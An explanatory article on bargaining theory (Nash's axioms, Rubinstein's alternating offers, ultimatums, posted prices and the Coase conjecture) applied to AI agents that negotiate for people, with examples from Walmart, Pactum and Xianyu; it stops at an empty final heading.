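# Ultimatum offers and posted prices when AI agents negotiate on people's behalf

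## What an AI agent does when it bargains for someone

In automated negotiation, software (the agent) settles the terms of a deal for a person or firm (the principal). The principal gives the agent a mandate, which is a set of goals, limits and instructions. Within that mandate, the agent makes offers, answers the other side's offers and may accept a deal in the principal's name. Newer agents run on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, so they can haggle in ordinary sentences with a person or another agent.

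An AI agent bargaining for someone can look for a price that both sides find reasonable, making concessions as the other side does, or it can set its terms and refuse to change them. Human bargainers have always had the same choice, and economists have developed a vocabulary for it, which one small sale is enough to introduce.

### A bicycle worth 40 dollars to one person and 100 to another

A seller owns a used bicycle. A dealer would give her 40 dollars for it, so she will take no less than 40 from anyone else. A buyer has seen an equally good bicycle in a shop for 100 dollars, so he will pay no more than 100. These are their reservation prices, the worst price each would accept rather than make no deal.

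The surplus is the total gain from the deal, which in a sale is the buyer's reservation price minus the seller's. Here it is 60 dollars. At a price *p* the seller gains *p* − 40 and the buyer gains 100 − *p*, so the two gains always add up to 60. At 70 dollars each side gains 30, and at 95 the seller gains 55 and the buyer 5. Haggling changes how they split the surplus, but neither side gains anything unless they trade.

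The disagreement point is what each side gets without a deal. If the seller goes to the dealer and the buyer goes to the shop, neither gains anything relative to those fallbacks. If the dealer raises his offer to 55, the seller's reservation price rises to 55 and the surplus shrinks to 45. In laboratory games, the experimenter sets the disagreement point. *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) had people divide 100 points with another person or with an agent built on GPT, OpenAI's family of models. The two sides took turns proposing a split, and both received zero if the third proposal failed.

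Deadlock means that the two sides make no deal although some price would have suited both. Suppose a seller would accept as little as 40 dollars and a buyer would pay as much as 100. If the seller refuses to go below 80 and the buyer refuses to go above 60, they make no deal and lose 60 dollars of possible gain. If the buyer's true limit were 30, no price would suit both, and making no deal would be the right result. An observer needs both reservation prices to tell these cases apart, but in ordinary bargaining each side knows only its own and guesses at the other's. This gives each side a reason to exaggerate, since a seller with a floor of 40 does better if the buyer believes her floor is 75.

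The seller makes an ultimatum, also known as a take-it-or-leave-it offer, by naming 90 dollars and refusing to consider any other offer. A posted price is an ultimatum made to every buyer at the same fixed price, such as a 75-dollar tag on a bicycle in a shop that doesn't haggle.

A seller who insists that 90 is her final price can still accept 70 a minute later, and she has good reason to, because selling at 70 gains her 30 and not selling gains her nothing. To make the ultimatum binding, she needs a commitment, a step that prevents her from changing her terms later or penalizes her for doing so. For example, she might leave the bicycle with a friend, tell him to sell it for 90 or not at all, and board a long flight. The friend has no authority to accept less and cannot reach her. Economists call this use of a representative strategic delegation, and a software agent with a fixed instruction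 could play the friend's part.

### Two equilibrium concepts

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each participant, in which nobody can do better by changing only their own. If the seller insists on at least 70 dollars and the buyer refuses to pay more than 70, neither gains by changing strategy alone. The same is true at 45 and at 95, so the equilibrium concept does not determine the price.

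Subgame perfection is a stricter test because it requires each side's strategy to remain its best choice at every point the bargaining could reach, even those it never does. This rules out threats that a side would not want to carry out. A buyer who has threatened to refuse any price above 50 would give up a gain of 10 by refusing a last offer of 90, so his threat fails the test unless some commitment prevents him from accepting.

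Predictions from subgame perfection usually assume that bargainers care only about money, an assumption that does not fit people well. Fu and colleagues, who took their three-stage game from experiments that the economists Jack Ochs and Alvin Roth published in 1989, note that behaviour in those experiments did not closely match the prediction. Language models learned from human writing, so there is no strong reason to expect them to fit the assumption either.

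### What the agent receives and what it decides alone

A language-model agent starts with a prompt that the other side does not see. For the bicycle, the prompt might be "Sell this for as much as you can, accept nothing under 40 dollars, keep that figure to yourself, and stay polite." The principal may write the whole prompt, or only fill in a few numbers on a form while the platform supplies the rest. The agent also needs a channel to the other side, such as a chat window, an email thread or a form that takes only numbers.

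In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) treat the prompt as the agent's mandate. They ran 9,840 negotiations in which one language model acted as buyer and another as seller, bargaining over a quantity of goods and a payment. The prompts contained the formulas for each side's profit, the possible levels of demand with their probabilities, and the cost of delay. The buyer's agent also knew which level of demand its firm faced. The prompts didn't specify which contract to propose or what to conclude from the other side's offers, so the agents had to work out how high to open, how fast to concede and when to accept.

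A principal who writes "get the best price you can" sets a goal but doesn't say whether the agent should yield or hold firm in pursuing it, which is a large part of what matters in bargaining.

FishBargain, an agent that staff of the Chinese company Alibaba built for sellers on its second-hand marketplace Xianyu, splits the work differently (Kong, Han and colleagues, 2025). If the seller lists the bicycle at 100 dollars with a bottom price of 40, and a buyer asks for 40% off, a price extractor turns the request into an offer of 60. A planner, itself a language model, then tries to predict the buyer's next move and picks one of seven actions, such as closing the deal, naming a new price, or rejecting the offer because the seller can't go below the bottom price. If the planner picks a new price, a separate routine draws one at random between two bounds based on the buyer's latest offer and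 the seller's bottom price. The system also picks a style of persuasion at random, such as promising free shipping or warning that the item may sell out soon. A language model then writes the message.

The seller supplies only the listing and a minimum price. The planner decides at each turn whether to concede or hold firm.

Kong and colleagues tested how firm the agent was in practice, using GPT-4o to judge whether each dialogue had ended in a deal and at what price. The full system reached a deal in 69% of dialogues, against 55% for a baseline without the added parts. They scored each deal on a scale from 0 at the bottom price to 1 at the full listed price. (Their text describes a high score as good for the buyer, but by their formula it is good for the seller.) The designers wanted an agent that sells at the highest possible price, but the full system averaged only 0.154, compared with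 0.048 for the baseline. On the bicycle, those scores would mean sales at about 49 and 43 dollars. A buyer willing to pay 100 dollars would then keep 51 of the 60 dollars of surplus even against the full system.

Concessions of this size may partly reflect trouble in reading the other side, since an agent that cannot tell a bluff from a real limit has little basis for deciding whether to give way. Wang, Chong and colleagues (September 2025) tested this skill separately in *Evaluating Multi-Turn Bargain Skills in LLM-Based Seller Agents*, using a catalogue of buyers' intentions that they had extracted from 10,000 real conversations on a second-hand marketplace. At each turn of a scripted negotiation, a model had to pick out what the buyer was trying to do from 20 candidate intentions. The best F1 score, which combines the share of a model's answers that were right with the share of true intentions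 it found, was 55%. Models did well on plain requests, such as whether an item was authentic, and badly on ambiguous or rare ones. Newer models may well do better.

AI agents, especially less capable ones, also do not always keep to limits written in words. In Liang and Xu's experiment, the least capable of three tiers of models accepted contracts that left one party with a loss in 19.2% of negotiations. The middle tier did so in 0.6%, and the most capable tier never did. Liang and Xu had deliberately left out the safeguards used in commercial systems, such as approval rules, checks against a cost database and human sign-off. They consider an automatic check on profit necessary with weaker models. Such a check moves part of the agent's mandate from the prompt into code, which the other side cannot change through persuasion.

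How agents communicate also affects how they split the surplus. When Liang and Xu removed conversation and let the agents exchange only numbers, the buyer's share rose from 41.9% to 51.3% in negotiations between copies of GPT-5-mini, but fell with some of Google's models.

### Where such agents work in 2026

Large companies use negotiating agents mainly for suppliers too small to justify a human buyer's time. Walmart is the best-known case. *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations*, by Van Hoek, DeWitt and colleagues, reports that the company had more than 100,000 suppliers and that about a fifth of them had signed standard terms, often without any negotiation. Hiring more people to bargain with those suppliers would have cost more than it brought in, so Walmart began using a chatbot to negotiate with the suppliers' human staff.

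The software came from Pactum, a company with Estonian founders, which still lists Walmart as a customer in *Enterprise procurement, already autonomous*. A client's purchasing team sets the request, the acceptable range and the rules for handing a case to a human, and the agent then negotiates with many suppliers at once. In an example from Pactum's *Capture savings your team could never reach*, the agent asks a supplier for a year-end discount of 2%. The supplier offers 1.5%, and the agent accepts because that is within the buyer's range. Anything outside the range goes to the client's staff. Pactum reports that it has run more than 50,000 such negotiations for over 50 companies, and that 63% of the suppliers it contacts start to negotiate.

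The agent in the illustration concedes readily within its range but not at all beyond it. That range may not match the principal's true limit. For example, a bicycle seller who would take 40 dollars might tell her agent to accept no less than 60. The agent would then refuse a buyer who stops at 55, even though the seller would have accepted. One remedy is Pactum's rule of passing such cases to a human, provided that someone has time to review them.

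Firms differ in how much they let the agent settle alone. *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (Revilla and Saenz, 2025) reports that Walmart's system agrees on replenishment terms for frequently bought, low-margin goods without human approval, whereas at the shipping company Maersk a human expert approves the final agreement.

The clearest examples in consumer trade come from China. Thousands of individual sellers on Xianyu tried FishBargain, which answers buyers when the seller is away and haggles for sellers who dislike doing it themselves. In June 2026, the Chinese outlet 读佳 reported in *闲鱼内测两大AI助手“鱼买买”“鱼卖卖”* that Xianyu was testing two assistants, one for buyers and one for sellers. The buyer's assistant can ask a seller about an item's condition and whether the price is negotiable. The seller's assistant writes listings, suggests prices and answers common questions at any hour.

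Shoppers have also begun to send agents into ordinary online shops. *“千问砍价”火了，有商家直呼“吃不消”*, a November 2026 article in the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻, describes customers who let Alibaba's assistant Qwen haggle with a shop's customer service while they do something else. One user reported that Qwen looked through their shopping cart, picked out a floor washer as a likely candidate for haggling, and got the price down from 2,099 yuan to 1,899 with a free gift. Some shops found the new customers tiring, and one posted a notice that welcomed friendly bargaining but asked people not to have an AI reopen the price repeatedly.

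In most of these cases, the agent negotiates with a person or a shop's service desk. So far, negotiations with an agent on each side are easier to find in experiments, such as Anthropic's Project Deal, in which agents traded employees' real belongings on their behalf.

### Reasonable divisions or fixed terms

Walmart's suppliers and Qwen's shoppers had mostly faced fixed terms because haggling over small sums was not worth anyone's time. Agents let people haggle with little effort, and so far this has led to more haggling. The shop's notice suggests that agents could also lead sellers to refuse to haggle. A seller who faces a thousand tireless hagglers has a new reason to fix one price and have its own agent refuse to negotiate, which the agent can do any number of times with little effort.

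Agents that bargain for people may look for a division both sides find reasonable, or they may fix their terms. If both sides fix their terms, they can miss a sale that would have benefited both. Suppose the bicycle seller's agent cannot accept less than 90 dollars and the buyer's agent cannot pay more than 55. Either instruction would have won its principal a good price from a more flexible counterpart. Together they prevent a sale, so the seller takes her bicycle to the dealer for 40 dollars and the buyer pays 100 at the shop.

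## Dividing the surplus by fairness axioms or by patience

Any price between 40 and 100 dollars leaves both the bicycle's seller and its buyer better off than no sale, so an agent that wants a reasonable price still has to choose one from that range. Some economists start with axioms, which are conditions that a reasonable division of the surplus should meet, and work out which division meets them all. Others model the haggling offer by offer and predict the resulting price.

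### Nash's product rule

The mathematician John Nash set out the best-known axioms in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). He assumed two highly rational bargainers of equal skill who know each other's preferences. He measured their gains in utility, a number for how much a person wants an outcome or a gamble. If no deal has a utility of 0 for someone and a certain deal has a utility of 10, an even chance of that deal or no deal has a utility of 5.

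Nash's axioms for a rule that divides the surplus are these:

- Efficiency: no other available deal would make both sides better off.
- Symmetry: if the two sides are in identical positions, they get equal utility.
- Scale invariance: multiplying all of one side's utility numbers by the same positive amount does not change the deal, because the new numbers describe the same preferences.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some deals become unavailable but the chosen one is still there, the choice stays the same.

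Only one rule satisfies all four axioms. It picks the deal that maximizes the product of the two sides' utility gains, measured from the disagreement point. If each side's utility is the dollars it gains, the product for the bicycle is (*p* − 40) × (100 − *p*). The product peaks at 900 when the price is 70 dollars and each side gains 30, compared with 800 at a price of 80 dollars.

The result changes if the buyer dislikes risk. Suppose his utility is the square root of the dollars he gains, so he values a sure gain of 15 dollars the same as a coin toss between 60 dollars and nothing. The product is now (*p* − 40) × √(100 − *p*), which peaks at a price of 80 dollars, where the seller gains 40 dollars and the buyer gains 20.

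This case also shows why the axioms leave no other choice. Scale invariance allows dividing the seller's utility by 40 and the buyer's by √20, so that each has a utility of exactly 1 at a price of 80 dollars. No available deal then gives the two sides a total utility above 2. (The total is about 1.97 at 70 dollars and about 1.96 at 90.) If one did, the two sides could agree on a lottery with a small chance of that deal and a large chance of the 80-dollar price. The product of their utilities would then be above 1, which contradicts the fact that the product peaks at 80 dollars.

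The real set of deals fits inside a larger, imaginary set that contains every pair of non-negative utilities adding up to 2 or less. The larger set is symmetric, so symmetry and efficiency together require a utility of 1 for each side. The 80-dollar price gives those utilities and is in the real set, so by independence it must be the choice there too.

Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, explains that a rule for dividing the surplus can be read as a prediction of what bargainers will agree on, as Nash read it, or as a recommendation like one an arbitrator might make. A rule that charges a buyer 10 dollars more because he is nervous about losing the deal is easier to defend as a prediction than as a fair recommendation.

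Nash's rule also gives the buyer a reason to hide his aversion to risk. If his agent reports that he values money in proportion to its amount, the rule sets the price at 70 instead of 80. Kıbrıs cites a 1979 result by Vincent Crawford and Hal Varian that, under Nash's rule, each side does best by reporting as little aversion to risk as possible, whatever the other reports. When both do this while dividing a single good, they split it equally.

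Lies about reservation prices can do more damage. A seller who reports a floor of 60 dollars instead of 40 raises the price from 70 to 80, because the rule then splits the difference between 60 and 100. If the buyer's agent also reports a ceiling of 55, no price satisfies both reports. Nash avoided this problem by assuming that the bargainers know each other's preferences, but an agent's mandate is normally hidden from the other side.

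### Two rivals to Nash's rule

Critics attack independence of irrelevant alternatives more than any other axiom. Suppose a marketplace caps the price of used bicycles at 70 dollars, and each side's utility equals its gain in dollars. Nash's rule still gives 70 because that price is still available, even though the cap has cut the seller's maximum gain from 60 dollars to 30 and left the buyer's at 60. *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives* (2025) makes the general objection that the axiom keeps a rule from responding when a smaller set of possible deals shifts bargaining power.

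Nash answered that two people who would settle on 70 with every price available should be just as willing to rule out prices above 70 before they start. The dispute is over whether a price they would not have agreed on can still strengthen one side's claim.

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, sided with the critics. They replaced independence with a monotonicity axiom, which says that if new deals become available and one side's best possible gain stays the same, the other side should not end up worse off. With Nash's other three axioms, this leads to a rule that gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain. Under the 70-dollar cap, the price is 60 dollars, where the seller gains 20 of a possible 30 and the buyer 40 of a possible 60. Without the cap, and with the square-root buyer, the price is about 77 dollars, and each side gets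 62% of its best possible gain in utility.

In *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations*, Kalai (1977) proposed the egalitarian solution, which gives both sides the same gain in utility. Unlike the other two rules, it never leaves anyone worse off when new deals become possible. But it lacks scale invariance, so someone has to decide how much of the seller's utility equals one unit of the buyer's. Kıbrıs shows that doubling one side's utility numbers changes the egalitarian division but not Nash's or Kalai and Smorodinsky's. For the bicycle, counting each dollar of the buyer's gain as two units instead of one raises the egalitarian price from 70 to 80, though nobody's preferences have changed.

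A principal who tells an agent to "split the gain evenly" usually means an even split in dollars. That works well enough when one person sells a bicycle to another of similar means, but it is less obviously right when a dollar matters far more to one side than to the other.

### When both agents follow a fair rule

The rules divide the surplus from the bicycle sale in the same way when each side's utility is the dollars it gains, but they divide it differently when the buyer's utility is the square root of his gain.

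| Rule | Price if the buyer's utility is his gain in dollars | Price if it is the square root of that gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 70 | 80 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 70 | about 77 |
| Egalitarian, equal gains in dollars | 70 | 70 |
| Egalitarian, equal gains in the utility units above | 70 | about 47 |

If the seller's agent insists on the Nash price and the buyer's agent on the Kalai-Smorodinsky price, they lose a surplus of 60 dollars over a difference of 3 dollars, even though each is asking only for what it considers fair. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) uses the same two rules to argue that cooperation can fail even when all payoffs are known, because what one agent considers fair can look like exploitation to another.

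*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies this failure among interacting agents that different principals trained separately. In one of its games, two agents must each choose option B or option S, and both get nothing if their choices differ. If both choose B, one agent gains 4 and the other 1. If both choose S, each gains 2. Three defensible rules lead to different outcomes in this game. Maximising the total gain picks B, and maximising the worse-off agent's gain picks S. Nash's rule, which maximises the product of the gains, picks a shared coin toss between B and S, because the average gains of 3 and 1.5 have a product of 4.5, compared with 4 for either option alone.

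One algorithm that Stastny and colleagues used teaches an agent to work towards the outcome its own rule favours and to punish a partner who departs from it. Two such agents with different rules will each treat the other as cheating. In their experiments, learning algorithms designed to produce cooperation failed in lopsided games like this one. Cooperation rose significantly when agents could adopt different rules depending on how the other behaved, but an agent willing to accept several rules can be exploited by a partner who insists on the rule that most benefits that partner. These were simple agents trained for particular games, so the experiments show how the failure happens but give little idea of how often it would occur with language models.

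The axioms single out a division but don't make anyone accept it. Nash wrote that two rational people "would simply agree" to it. The economist Eric van Damme later supplied a procedure, which Kıbrıs describes. Each side names a rule for dividing the surplus. If the rules conflict, neither side may receive more than its own rule gave it, and both rules are applied again to the remaining deals.

Suppose the seller names Nash's rule and the square-root buyer names Kalai and Smorodinsky's. The limits leave only prices between about 77 and 80. Nash's rule still gives 80, because removing the other deals doesn't change its result. The buyer's rule now gives about 78.60, and that price moves closer to 80 with every repetition. Van Damme proved that, for a large class of rules, the only equilibrium is for both sides to name Nash's. This settles which rule to use only if both agents have agreed to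 van Damme's procedure or a platform imposes it.

### Rubinstein's alternating offers

In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein published a model in which the price depends on patience, with no appeal to fairness. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) sets it out in detail. The seller proposes a price, and the buyer accepts or refuses. If he refuses, a round passes and he makes a proposal. They take turns until one accepts, with no limit on the number of rounds.

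The seller and the buyer both value a gain less the later it comes. Each side's patience is a discount factor between 0 and 1. For a seller with a patience of 0.9, a gain of 10 dollars in the next round is worth 9 dollars now. The seller's patience is *d*₁ and the buyer's is *d*₂.

Let *x* be the share of the surplus that the seller gets when it is her turn to propose, and *y* the share that the buyer gets when it is his. The buyer can always refuse and make the next proposal himself, which is worth *d*₂*y* to him now. The seller has to leave him that much and has no reason to leave him more, so

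*x* = 1 − *d*₂*y*.

The same reasoning applies when the buyer proposes, so

*y* = 1 − *d*₁*x*.

Putting the second equation into the first gives the share of whoever proposes first:

*x* = (1 − *d*₂) / (1 − *d*₁*d*₂).

If both sides have a patience of 0.9, the seller's share is 0.1/0.19, or about 53%, and she proposes a price of about 71.60 dollars. The buyer gains 28.40 by accepting. If he refused, he could propose 68.40 in the next round and gain 31.60, but after a round's wait that is worth 28.40 to him, so he accepts the first offer.

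If the buyer's patience is only 0.8, the seller's share rises to 0.2/0.28, about 71%, and the price rises by more than 11 dollars, to about 82.90. The seller doesn't have to threaten anything, because the buyer can work out how much he would lose by refusing. A principal might also try to gain this advantage by telling an agent to act as though it were patient.

These strategies form the only subgame-perfect equilibrium. Avner Shaked and John Sutton's proof compares the best and worst cases. Let *m* be the smallest share the seller could get in any such equilibrium when she proposes, and *M* the largest the buyer could get when he does. The buyer will accept anything above *d*₂*M*, so *m* is at least 1 − *d*₂*M*. The seller can refuse his proposals and wait for her turn, so *M* is at most 1 − *d*₁*m*. Together, these bounds imply that *m* is at least the *x* in the formula. A matching argument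 shows that the seller's largest possible share is at most *x*, so her share when she proposes must be exactly *x*.

A final round can change the price a great deal. Suppose bargaining over the bicycle ends after the third proposal, as it did in Fu and colleagues' experiment, and the seller makes the first and third proposals. In the last round she could take almost all of the 60-dollar surplus. In the second round, waiting for that is worth 54 dollars to her, so the buyer would have to offer her 54 and keep 6. In the first round his 6 is worth 5.40, so she can ask a price of 94.60. Without a final round, the same two people would settle at 71.60.

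The form of the waiting cost matters just as much. If each round costs a fixed sum instead of a fraction of the gain, a small difference between the two sides' costs determines who gets all or nearly all of the surplus. Suppose a round costs the seller 1 dollar and the buyer 2. If the seller proposes first, she takes the entire surplus, at a price of 100. If the costs are reversed and she still proposes first, she gains only 1 dollar and sells at 41. Few people bargain this way, and a principal who pays a fixed fee for each message an agent sends should not expect a few cents in fees to decide who gets the whole surplus. When the two costs are equal and small, the model allows many outcomes, some with delays before agreement.

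### What happens as offers come faster

The seller has an advantage from speaking first because the buyer loses value by waiting a round for his turn, so the advantage shrinks as rounds get shorter. When both sides have a patience of 0.99 per round, the seller's opening price is 70.15 dollars, close to Nash's 70. In *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) proved the general result that the equilibrium approaches a Nash solution as the incentive to settle quickly becomes negligible.

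A difference in patience still affects the price in this limit. If the seller has a patience of 0.9 and the buyer 0.8, shortening the rounds while keeping each side's loss per hour the same lowers the price from 82.90 dollars towards about 80.80. The limiting price maximises a weighted version of Nash's product, in which each side's gain is raised to an exponent that is larger for the side that loses less by waiting.

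Binmore and colleagues also considered bargainers who do not mind waiting but fear that talks will collapse. After each refusal, there is some chance that an outside event ends the bargaining, such as another buyer turning up. The outcome then depends on attitudes to risk instead of patience. Against the square-root buyer, a seller who proposes first would ask for about 82.10 dollars if the chance of collapse is 10% per refusal, and about 80.20 if it is 1%. As the chance approaches zero, the price approaches 80, the same price Nash's axioms gave. This helps explain the axioms' treatment of the nervous buyer, since a person who fears losing a deal will pay more to be sure of it.

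The offer-by-offer model also helps in choosing the disagreement point. Suppose the seller values keeping the bicycle at 40 dollars, and a dealer then offers her 55. Using 55 as the disagreement point in Nash's rule would raise the price from 70 to 77.50. In the 1989 survey by Binmore and colleagues, an outside offer has no effect unless it exceeds what the seller would get by bargaining. If offers are rapid and both sides are equally patient, the price stays at 70, because the buyer knows the seller would not give up 70 from him for 55 from the dealer. If the dealer offered 80, the buyer would have to pay 80.

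This result holds if a bargainer can leave only after refusing an offer from the other side, which gives the other side a last chance to improve it. But if a seller can leave as soon as the buyer refuses her own offer, as in a quick deal by telephone, she can present that offer as final. Shaked found that the model then has several equilibria, and the buyer believes her in only some of them. Whoever designs the channel between two software agents decides, perhaps without noticing, when each agent can leave.

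Rubinstein's result can fail for very fast agents because it requires prices that can vary by arbitrarily small amounts. If two sides are dividing one dollar in whole cents and both have a patience above 0.99 per round, any division can be an equilibrium, because no one gains enough from giving up a cent to avoid another round. For the bicycle in whole cents, the threshold is about 0.9998. An agent that answers within a second, for a principal who loses a tenth of the gain by waiting a day, loses only about a millionth of it per round, so its patience is well above that threshold. The model no longer predicts a price for such agents, and they may have to rely on habit or a shared idea of fairness to settle on one. Binmore and colleagues judged that prices usually vary finely enough for this not to matter, which was sensible for people in 1989.

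### The assumption that nobody can commit

Rubinstein's bargainers can go back on anything they have said, so a buyer has no reason to believe a seller who says 95 dollars is her final price. If both sides could bind themselves in advance, any price between 40 and 100 dollars could again be an equilibrium, and the model would no longer predict a single price. Nash's demand game, in which both sides make binding demands at the same time, has the same problem.

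Binmore and colleagues left such commitments out of the main model because they agreed with the economist Thomas Schelling, who had used many examples to argue that people can seldom make them in earnest. They added that take-it-or-leave-it offers will be "overwhelmingly important" where they are realistic. A seller who cannot accept less than 95 dollars can get 95 from this buyer, however patient the buyer is.

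## How an ultimatum or a posted price takes the surplus, and what it loses

A bargainer who cannot retreat from an offer leaves the other side to choose between that offer and no deal. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, illustrated this with a buyer who values a house at 20,000 dollars and wants to pay 16,000. The seller has no reason to believe that 16,000 is his limit, so he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit 5,000 dollars if he pays more. He then shows the bet to the seller. Any higher price would now cost him over 21,000 dollars, more than the house is worth to him. Unless the seller has a better offer or refuses out of spite, she sells for 16,000.

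The buyer gains by giving up a choice. In Schelling's words, "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself." But the third party wins nothing if the house sells for 16,000, so the seller can offer him a small sum to cancel the bet, and then the haggling starts again. The buyer is safer if nobody can reach the third party in time.

Schelling also imagined a society in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. If both sides know each other's limits, whoever makes the first firm offer wins, because the other can only take it or lose the deal. But if they bargain by post, each may sign a binding letter before the other's arrives, and then neither can accept the other's offer.

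### An ultimatum when the seller knows the buyer's limit

The ultimatum game is the simplest model of a firm first offer. The bicycle's seller names one price, the buyer accepts or refuses, and the bargaining ends. Economists solve it by backward induction, starting from the last decision and working back to the first.

The buyer decides last. He gains something by accepting any price below 100 dollars and nothing by refusing, so he accepts. The seller can predict this, so she demands 99 dollars, the highest whole-dollar price below 100. At 100 he gains nothing either way, so she can't count on him to accept. At 99 she gains 59 dollars and he gains 1. If he could make the ultimatum instead, he would offer 41 dollars.

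The game has other Nash equilibria, such as one in which the buyer plans to refuse any price above 60 and the seller therefore asks for 60. Subgame perfection rules this one out, because the buyer would not want to carry out the threat to refuse. In experiments, many people refuse very unequal offers, which complicates the prediction.

The sale still goes through at 99 dollars, so the two sides together gain the full 60 dollars. The ultimatum starts to waste surplus when the seller has to guess the buyer's limit.

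### One price for a buyer whose limit she must guess

Suppose the seller knows only that the buyer's limit is equally likely to be anywhere between 40 and 100 dollars. If she posts a price *p*, the chance of a sale is (100 − *p*)/60 and a sale gains her *p* − 40, so her expected gain is

(*p* − 40) × (100 − *p*) / 60.

Her expected gain is the Nash product for the bicycle divided by 60, so it also peaks at 70 dollars, although fairness plays no part in this calculation. At 70 dollars she sells half the time and gains 30 dollars per sale, so her expected gain is 15 dollars. At 99 dollars she would sell to only one buyer in 60, and her expected gain would be just under a dollar.

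A buyer who pays 70 dollars has a limit somewhere between 70 and 100, so he gains 15 on average. Only half of all buyers have a limit that high, so the expected gain for a buyer is 7.50. Together, the buyer and seller expect to gain 22.50. If every worthwhile sale took place, they would expect to gain 30, because the average buyer values the bicycle at 70 and the seller values it at 40.

The posted price therefore loses half of the possible sales but only a quarter of the possible surplus, since the buyers who refuse it are those who value the bicycle least. If the seller cut her price to 60, another sixth of all buyers would accept, and she would gain 20 dollars from each. Averaged over all buyers, that adds 3.33 dollars, but she would lose 5 dollars by charging 10 less to the half who would have paid 70.

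### Why a committed seller should not haggle

The seller could do better by starting high and coming down only for buyers who refuse, if buyers didn't hold out for the lower price. Suppose she asks 75 dollars for the bicycle and tells the buyer that if he refuses, there is one chance in four that she will offer it for 60, and otherwise she will leave. If every buyer with a limit above 75 accepted at once, she would expect to gain about 15.80 dollars, compared with 15 from a posted price.

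A buyer with a limit of 78 dollars gains 3 dollars by accepting the offer of 75, but 4.50 on average by refusing and hoping for the lower offer. Every buyer with a limit between 75 and 80 will therefore refuse, and the seller's expected gain falls to about 13.30.

She would get the same result by posting a price at random, 60 a quarter of the time and 80 the rest. Either way, a buyer with a limit above 80 always gets the bicycle and pays 75 on average, while a buyer with a limit between 60 and 80 gets it a quarter of the time and pays 60. If buyers are risk-neutral, any haggling scheme is equivalent to a lottery over posted prices, and no lottery earns her more on average than the best price in it. Riley and Zeckhauser (1983), in *Optimal Selling Strategies*, proved more generally that a seller who can commit to any strategy and meets risk-neutral buyers one at a time does best to quote each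 of them a single take-it-or-leave-it price. This holds whether the seller has one item or many, and whether she knows the distribution of buyers' limits or has to learn it.

The result has exceptions. If a buyer fears losing the deal, the seller can ask him for a bid and promise to accept higher bids with higher probability. A very nervous buyer will then bid close to his limit. When there are only a few buyers, the seller may also gain from being able to call earlier ones back. In one of Riley and Zeckhauser's examples with two buyers, this option raises her expected profit by about 7%. They did not cover buyers who value their time differently, and those differences could give a seller another reason to haggle.

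The best price also depends on how easily the seller can find another buyer. The 70-dollar price is right for the last available buyer. If many more are waiting and each costs her 60 cents to attract, Riley and Zeckhauser's formula gives a price of about 94 dollars, which means turning away nine buyers in ten. An agent that finds buyers cheaply would therefore give a seller good reason to ask for more and refuse to bargain.

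### The pressure on a seller who cannot commit

All of this assumes that the seller sends the buyer away after he refuses. If he refuses 70 dollars and stays, she has learned that his limit is probably below 70, and she would rather sell for 55 than not at all. If he refuses 55, she will drop to 47.50 for the same reason.

A buyer who foresees the cut to 55 dollars will wait. If his limit is 100 dollars, he gains 30 by paying 70 now, but with a patience of 0.9, paying 55 in the next round is worth 40.50 to him now. He therefore refuses too, and nobody buys at 70. The seller has to open lower, and buyers who expect further cuts will refuse that price as well.

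Coase (1972), in *Durability and Monopoly*, made this argument about a monopolist who sells a long-lasting good, using the example of a person who owned all the land in the United States. The Coase conjecture is that if such a seller can change the price quickly, its opening price will be close to its cost, and it will make almost no profit from its monopoly.

In the equilibrium that follows Coase's reasoning, if both sides have a patience of 0.9 per round, the bicycle's seller opens at about 54.40 dollars and expects to gain 7.20, less than half of what she would get if she could commit to 70. At a patience of 0.99, she opens at about 45.50 and expects to gain 2.70. Shorter rounds make both sides more patient per round, so if a seller's agent could revise its price every second and buyers knew this, it would open barely above 40.

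Theorists have found several ways the seller can avoid this result. McAfee and Wiseman (2008), in *Capacity Choice Counters the Coase Conjecture*, explain that it depends on how low buyers' limits go. If no buyer's limit were below 50 dollars, the opening price would fall towards 50 and stop there. Lawrence Ausubel and Raymond Deneckere showed that if limits go down to the seller's cost, as they do here, other equilibria exist in which the seller keeps a high price. In these, buyers would respond to an unexpected cut by expecting the price to keep falling towards cost and waiting for it to do so, which gives her a reason never to make the first cut.

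McAfee and Wiseman's own solution applies to sellers with many units. Selling to everyone at once requires a large sales operation. If building one costs anything, the seller chooses to sell slowly, and buyers who know this pay more to avoid the wait. McAfee and Wiseman calculated that the seller keeps at least 29.8% of the profit she could make by committing to a price.

Evidence from outside the laboratory also goes against the conjecture. In Marginal Revolution's *A Beautiful Theory Falls to Ugly Data* (2026), the economist Alex Tabarrok describes a test he and Tim Groseclose ran on e-books, which last indefinitely, cost almost nothing to copy and are easy to reprice. They used the prices of public-domain e-books to estimate the cost of supplying an e-book. Other e-books were first priced well above that cost, kept selling over many periods, and sometimes rose in price.

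Tabarrok and Groseclose disagree about why the price doesn't collapse. Tabarrok thinks that firms can commit to a price, as they commit to many other things. Groseclose prefers a theory by Simon Board and Marek Pycia, in which a customer who doesn't buy will borrow from a library or choose another book, and won't come back. Customers with little to gain from waiting leave at once, so the seller has no remaining customers to cut the price for. The e-book data show that the price doesn't collapse, but not which explanation is right. If Groseclose is right, a seller's software agent could hold a price without any special way of committing to it, provided that buyers soon turn to something else.

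Reputation also helps sellers commit. Riley and Zeckhauser observed that large, well-known stores are the most likely to have fixed prices, whereas the owner of an antique shop on a country road can hardly claim that one discount will ruin her. Schelling noted that bargainers commonly refuse a favour by saying they would have to grant it to everyone, an excuse that also relies on reputation because it works only if others would hear about the favour.

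### When neither side knows the other's limit

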